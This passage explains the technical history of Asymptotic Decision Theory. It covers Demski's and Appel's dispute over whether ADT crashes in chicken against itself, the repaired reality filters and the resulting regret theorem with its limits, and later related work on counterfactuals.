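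Demski argues that all three pass the reality filter, because putting ADT itself in player 1's place recovers the real game each time. Spoofer has the highest achievable utility, because in it a player who always goes straight makes the other swerve. Each agent therefore acts on Spoofer, in effect assuming that it moves first, so both go straight and crash.

Demski acknowledges that Chicken lies outside the conditions of the 2016 optimality theorem, but wanted to know why ADT fails there. Demski attributes the failure to the filter, which checks whether an embedder matches reality when given the whole ADT agent, and argues that it should instead check this for the strategy the agent finally selects. Spoofer would fail that test, because it predicts a win for "always straight" but the agent crashes.

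A commenter under the post turned this into the condition that an embedder's value for the selected strategy, its value for the agent itself and the real expected utility should all be approximately equal. The commenter thought this was clearly necessary for reasonable counterfactuals but not obviously sufficient. Demski suspected that such a filter might turn ADT into something like LIDT. There is reason to worry about that, since the filter would test an embedder's value for a strategy only when the agent selects that strategy, and LIDT has trouble with actions it doesn't take.

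The argument about chicken damaged ADT's reputation. In December 2017, Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* recommended policy selection partly because it handles Agent Simulates Predictor "without getting game theory horribly wrong". Appel recalls that researchers set ADT aside for quite a while because they thought it crashed when it played against itself.

### The dispute over Spoofer

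In the rewrite, Appel argues that it doesn't, and that Demski's argument used the name "ADT" for two different agents. The opponent inside Spoofer has only one embedder, in which it faces the strategy being tested. If that strategy is "always straight", the opponent learns to swerve. The real opponent has all three embedders on its list, so it may act differently.

Appel supposes that ADT did settle on going straight. It would crash on every turn while Spoofer kept predicting that the opponent would swerve, so Spoofer would eventually fail the filter. The other two embedders would then recommend swerving, and ADT would swerve, which contradicts the assumption.

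The commenter who had helped invent ADT first welcomed this correction, then became suspicious of it. Their objection to the evil problem, that an embedder can't contain the 2016 agent, also applies to an ADT opponent in chicken. They avoided this problem by giving both players the same fixed ε and writing it into the embedder. Player 2 is then an ADT agent that knows who player 1 is. If player 1 is also ADT, the embedder describes the real game. Its output is provably equal to U_t, so the inductor gives the two the same value and Spoofer passes the filter, even if the players crash every time. If player 1 is a bot that never swerves, Spoofer predicts that player 2 will swerve. ADT expects to do as well as the bot, so it never swerves.

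Appel replied that this could not last. If ADT always goes straight, the inductor learns that ADT and the bot take the same action, so it must expect the same utility for both in Spoofer. The commenter answered that Appel was plugging in actions where the original theory plugs in whole agents. Two programs that always make the same move can still get different results from an opponent that knows which one it is facing, because the opponent can swerve for the bot and go straight against ADT.

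Appel then recalled the 2016 paper's requirement that embedders be continuous. The commenter agreed that this would rule out the version of Spoofer they had in mind. So whether ADT crashes might depend on whether it can consider discontinuous embedders. The commenter added that the 2016 optimality proof relies on continuity and so cannot apply to chicken.

Appel's own version avoids this form of Spoofer because its embedders take only actions as inputs, so they can't represent an opponent that treats two agents differently when they make the same move. Appel's argument shows that ADT does not settle on always going straight, but not that it settles on swerving. Delusion recommends swerving only while the opponent is likely to go straight. If both players reliably swerved, Delusion would recommend going straight and would still pass the filter.

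The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Demski remarks that ADT does not learn the desired counterfactual structure when it plays this game against a copy of itself, but gives no details. As an invented example of how it can go wrong, suppose each player gets 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1. The agent has two embedders, Copy and Delusion. Under Copy, cooperating yields 0.8. Under Delusion, defecting yields 0.2 + 0.8p, where p is the probability that the agent cooperates. This is more than 0.8 whenever p is above 0.75.

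Both embedders always pass the filter, so the agent ends up cooperating on about 75% of turns. Its copy makes the same move each time, and each averages 0.65 a turn, compared with 0.8 if they always cooperated. The continuity condition doesn't help, because neither embedder distinguishes agents that make the same move. Demski's proposed test would detect the error in Delusion, which predicts about 0.8 for defecting when the agent gets 0.2. The repair in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* includes a similar test.

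## The repaired filter and the guarantee it supports

In September 2018 Appel proposed a guarantee for ADT and called it Conjecture 1. It applies when every embedder on the agent's list is regret-free, meaning that an agent optimising for it would never do better by optimising for something else. ADT should then have sublinear regret against am_E for every embedder E whose filter stays above some positive level.

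Appel first tried to prove this with a money pump, a set of trades that would earn unlimited profits if the conjecture were false. The trades work when one wrong embedder keeps outscoring the accurate one by a fixed margin, because the agent then acts on that embedder and the trader's risks cancel out. When several wrong embedders are almost tied for the lead, the trader needs contracts that become void unless the agent picks a particular embedder, and their prices may leave no profit.

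### A game of chicken that defeats the conjecture

Appel then looked for a counterexample in the game of chicken, played by two copies of the same ADT agent. Swerving always earns 0.8. Going straight earns 1 if the other player swerves and 0 if they crash. The agent's strategies are "swerve", "straight" and "swerve with probability 90%", which each player randomizes independently. The agent's list contains Copy, in which the other player uses the same strategy, and Delusion, in which the other player is the real ADT agent.

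Under Copy, a player who swerves with probability s earns

0.8s + s(1 − s) = 1.8s − s².

The first term comes from swerving and the second from going straight while the other player swerves. The total reaches its maximum of 0.81 at s = 0.9, so Copy's argmax agent swerves 90% of the time. Appel notes that adding strategies with other probabilities would not change the result.

Under Delusion, the value of going straight equals the probability that the other player swerves. If the agent predictably used Copy, that probability would be 0.9. Since this is more than 0.81, the agent would switch to Delusion.

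The agent can't predictably use Delusion either. It would go straight whenever it expected its copy to swerve more than 80% of the time, and swerve whenever it expected less, so the probability of swerving would settle at 0.8. (Appel's text mistakenly gives 0.8 as the probability of going straight.) Both actions would then be worth 0.8 under Delusion. Copy gives 0.81, so the agent would switch back to Copy.

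The inductor therefore can't predict which embedder the agent will use, which is possible only if the two embedders' values are almost equal. Delusion must also give 0.81, so the other player must swerve 81% of the time. If Copy leads to swerving 90% of the time and Delusion leads to going straight, the agent must use Copy on 90% of turns, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| Embedder in use | Share of turns | What both players do | Value according to the embedder | Real average |
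|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | Swerve with probability 90% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Delusion | 10% | Go straight | 0.81 | 0 |

The agent averages 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 a turn, which is 0.081 less than either embedder offers. Both still pass the original filter, because each gives 0.729 when the agent is plugged in. Appel was moderately sure this is the only stable solution but had no proof. Appel also could not show in September that both embedders were regret-free, and left the conjecture open. A month later, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* treated the game as a counterexample.

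### Two new filters

The error is in the Delusion row of the table, which gives 0.81 for going straight. Plugging in the whole agent instead and conditioning on its having picked Delusion gives 0, because the other player runs the same program and has picked Delusion too. The first calculation holds the opponent fixed, as causal decision theory does, while the second treats the agent's choice as evidence about the opponent, as evidential decision theory does. Appel considers the second a better estimate of what the agent will get.

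The agent can't use the second number everywhere, because conditional estimates are unreliable for choices it almost never makes. The rich trader from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* could lower an embedder's conditional value and so keep the agent from ever using that embedder.

Appel's solution multiplies each discrepancy by the probability of the choice it concerns. An error about a choice the agent almost never makes then counts for almost nothing, and an error about a common choice counts nearly in full.

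The first new filter, which Appel posted in a comment under the September rewrite, tests an embedder E against reality separately for each choice the agent might make:

Σ_F ℙ_t(ADT = am_F) · |𝔼_t(E(ADT) | ADT = am_F) − 𝔼_t(U | ADT = am_F)| < δ_t.

The sum runs over all embedders F on the list, "ADT = am_F" means that the agent acts on F, and δ_t is again the tolerance. Suppose an agent acts on each of two embedders half the time and earns 0.5 either way. An embedder that gives 0.9 for the first case and 0.1 for the second is right on average, so it passes the original filter. Under the repaired filter, its score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so it fails.

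Delusion passes this test as well. With the real agent plugged in, it correctly gives 0.81 when the agent picks Copy and 0 when the agent picks Delusion. The second filter therefore compares the two calculations that came apart in chicken. Written out from Appel's description, it requires

ℙ_t(ADT = am_E) · |𝔼_t(E(am_E)) − 𝔼_t(E(ADT) | ADT = am_E)| < γ_t,

where γ_t is another shrinking tolerance. In the 90/10 solution, Delusion scores 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 and fails once the tolerance is smaller than that. Copy scores zero, because both of its calculations give 0.81.

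The agent never stops using Delusion completely. If it uses Delusion on a share q of turns, Delusion assigns 0.9(1 − q) to going straight and scores 0.9q(1 − q) on the filter. When q is very small, Delusion passes the filter again, and the value it assigns is higher than Copy's 0.81. With the tolerance fixed at 0.01, the agent would keep using Delusion on about 1.1% of turns and would average about 0.80. As the tolerance shrinks, the average approaches 0.81.

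An embedder that the agent never uses passes the second filter automatically, and the agent then relies on the embedder's own value. The repaired agent avoids the trap in the 5-and-10 problem this way. A rich trader may keep the conditional value of the $10 bill near zero, but as long as the agent rarely takes that bill, the discrepancy gets almost no weight. The accurate embedder still gives a value of 10, so the agent takes the bill and the trader loses its bets.

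### The regret theorem

With both filters in place, Appel proved a version of the conjecture. If some embedder E on the finite list meets four conditions, then

limsup_{T→∞} (1/T) · Σ_{t=1}^{T} (E_t(am_E,t) − U_t) ≤ 0.

The agent's average real utility eventually matches or exceeds what E gives for its own argmax agent. The conditions are:

1. The average difference between the inductor's estimate of the real utility and the real utility goes to zero.
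2. The average difference between the inductor's estimate of E_t(am_E,t) and its true value goes to zero.
3. E passes the new reality filter in the limit.
4. E passes the second filter in the limit.

The other embedders no longer have to be regret-free. Conditions 1 and 2 let Appel replace true values with the inductor's estimates, so it is enough to show that 𝔼_t(U_t) can't keep falling below 𝔼_t(E_t(am_E,t)) by some fixed amount. Appel uses a lemma to split the expected utility into one part for each embedder the agent might pick, weighted by the probability of picking it, then sets aside the embedders with negligible probability and considers three cases.

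In the first case, one of the remaining embedders clearly fails a filter while E has a value well above zero. The failing embedder scores zero, so the agent will not pick it, yet the market still assigns a substantial probability to the agent picking it. A trader can profit by betting against that outcome, but can do this only finitely many times against a logical inductor.

In the second case, an embedder clearly fails, but the utility available from E is almost zero. Utility is never negative, so the agent can't get much less than that.

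The third case covers turns on which every embedder with a non-negligible chance of being picked passes the filters, at least approximately. For each of these embedders, the filters make three numbers almost equal: the real utility when the agent picks it, its own value for the agent in that event, and its value for its argmax agent. The last of these must be at least about as high as E's, or the agent would have picked E. Averaging over the possible choices gives the result. If E's value for its argmax agent is 0.6 and the negligible embedders together have a probability of 2%, the agent's expected utility is at least about 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588, and Appel can make the 2% as small as needed.

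### How demanding the conditions are

Condition 1 is the mildest. The deductive process reveals each turn's utility soon afterwards, so a trader should be able to profit from a lasting error by Kelly betting, which means staking a fraction of its wealth on each favourable bet. Appel could not make this work in an ordinary logical inductor, because traders have no access to their maximum possible loss on existing bets. If the inductor supplied that figure, condition 1 would hold automatically.

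Condition 2 concerns an agent that may not be the one acting, so evidence about its results may be scarce. Suppose one coin toss fixes its payoff for turns 1 to 10, a second for turns 11 to 100 and a third for turns 101 to 1,000, and each result is revealed only after its stretch ends. An estimate of one half is reasonable on every turn, but each new stretch is long enough to pull the running average far from one half. Appel has to assume the environment does not behave like this.

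Condition 3 has the same problem as the original filter, since the tolerance may shrink too fast for the accurate embedder to pass. Appel adds that the embedder's discrepancy might even shrink more slowly than any computable rate.

Condition 4 restricts which problems the theorem covers. In chicken, only Copy meets the condition. Delusion is arguably the more literal description, since the opponent is a separate player running the same program. Appel observes that the known toy games of this kind always have a second, equally accurate embedder in which the agent's action influences the opponent. But this pattern comes from only a few examples, and someone still has to include the second embedder in the list. If the list contained Delusion but not Copy, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

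### A guarantee that can require two-boxing

Agent Simulates Predictor shows that the guarantee may be worth little. The embedder that leaves the market's prediction p tied to the real agent, so that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, passes both new filters. It passes because it describes the real payoff correctly whatever the agent does, and because conditioning on the agent's choice doesn't change p. Conditions 1 and 2 are easy to meet here, since the payoff depends only on a price and the agent's action.

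This embedder's argmax agent takes both boxes. ADT earns $1,000 less than that agent on every turn it takes only one box, so by the theorem the share of turns on which it does so must tend to zero. The inductor learns this, p falls towards zero, and ADT's earnings fall to about $1,000 a turn, compared with about $999,000 under the original filter. So the repair that stops the crashes in chicken also removes ADT's best-known success, unless the list of embedders leaves out the one that recommends taking both boxes.

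A commenter under *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that a small loss relative to the argmax agent is a poor standard because that agent may do badly, for example by taking both boxes when the predictor uses the same logical inductor. The evil problem is another example.

The commenter also knew of no problem in which the repaired ADT does better than LIDT. Suppose the list includes an embedder that returns the inductor's conditional expectation for each action. This embedder always passes both filters. For any rival that the agent uses regularly, the second filter forces the rival's value for its recommended action to match that conditional expectation. That value can be no higher than the value from the LIDT-like embedder, which recommends whichever action has the highest expectation. ADT therefore has an advantage only on choices the agent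 rarely makes, such as the $10 bill in the rich trader's trap, and LIDT already handles that case by exploring.

### Longer lists and longer plans

The theorem requires a finite list. Appel hoped to extend it to a list that grows slowly enough for the agent to eventually learn any sufficiently well-behaved computable environment, but *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* describes four obstacles to this.

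The lemma that splits expected utility into parts relies on a trade with a bounded number of shares. Each new embedder adds shares to the trade, so the bound fails if the list of embedders keeps growing.

The first case of the proof also weakens. As the list gets longer, an embedder with a smaller probability can still matter to the total, so a trader may earn less from each mistake. If the profits were 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the trader would never earn more than about $1.65 in total, and a logical inductor could keep making the mistake forever. Appel suspected that one could get around this by showing that the combined probability of all the failing embedders goes to zero.

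The third obstacle is that the filter weights discrepancy by probability. Limiting the product to δ limits the discrepancy itself only to δ divided by the probability. With a tolerance of 0.001, an embedder that the agent picks half the time can be wrong by at most 0.002, but one that it picks 1% of the time can be wrong by 0.1. If the list gains one embedder per turn, the tolerances must shrink faster than 1/t to limit these errors.

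The fourth obstacle, and the largest in Appel's view, is that smaller tolerances make it harder for the accurate embedder to pass. The list can grow only as fast as the tolerances shrink, and nobody knows how fast they can shrink without excluding the accurate embedder. Appel also thought that a growing list might invalidate the argument that this embedder's discrepancy goes to zero.

The theorem also covers only one choice at a time. It compares what the agent earned on turn t with what am_E would have earned on that turn, given everything that had already happened. Suppose the agent signs a contract on turn 1 that halves all its later income. From turn 2 on, am_E's income is halved too, so the agent can have no regret while earning half of what it could have. The guarantee can also hold for an agent that refuses to press a button that would shock it once and then pay it forever.

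### Later work on the same problem

No later work appears to extend the October 2018 theorem. The closest alternative is the learning scheme of Oesterheld and colleagues, which does not use embedders. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward for it. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation on some turns and keeping a running total of the rewards received minus the rewards promised. It also estimates the reward for each choice it makes. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note that applies the scheme to updateless agents, uses two of the scheme's properties. In the long run the agent's average reward is at least its average estimate, and its estimates can stay below a hypothesis's promises only if that hypothesis's running total falls without limit.

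In chicken, a hypothesis that recommended going straight and predicted a utility of 0.81 would lose 0.81 from its total each time both copies followed it, so the agent could safely ignore it. This approach doesn't require specifying what would have happened under another action. But the agent has to try recommendations, including bad ones, and ADT was meant to make such trials unnecessary.

Appel was later the first author of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which extends a general theory of regret in bandit problems and reinforcement learning to infra-Bayesianism, an approach in which an agent works with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for learning among several agents. It starts from a problem that ADT shares, which is that the standard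 theory of reinforcement learning treats an agent as separate from its environment.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski lists ADT among the results that had to assume CDT and EDT agree. Demski argues that they should agree, because if an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and is certain to lose on. But Demski thinks an agent should not calculate its counterfactuals from its conditional expectations.

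The reason is the troll bridge problem. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but a troll may blow up the bridge, which makes crossing worth −10. In the version that concerns Demski, an agent that relies on conditional expectations can prove that crossing would lead to the explosion, so it never crosses. The proof depends on the step "if I had proved that crossing is bad, I would not cross". An agent whose counterfactual value for crossing could stay high even after such a proof would cross anyway, so the proof would fail. Its conditional expectation for crossing could then also be high, and the two values would agree in practice.

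Demski therefore wants the two kinds of expectation to approach each other as the agent gets good feedback, but not to be equal by definition. Appel's second filter is similar in that it calculates the two values separately and requires them to agree only for choices the agent has a real chance of making. Demski had not yet constructed a theory like this, and did not expect any of the proposals under discussion to solve counterfactual mugging.
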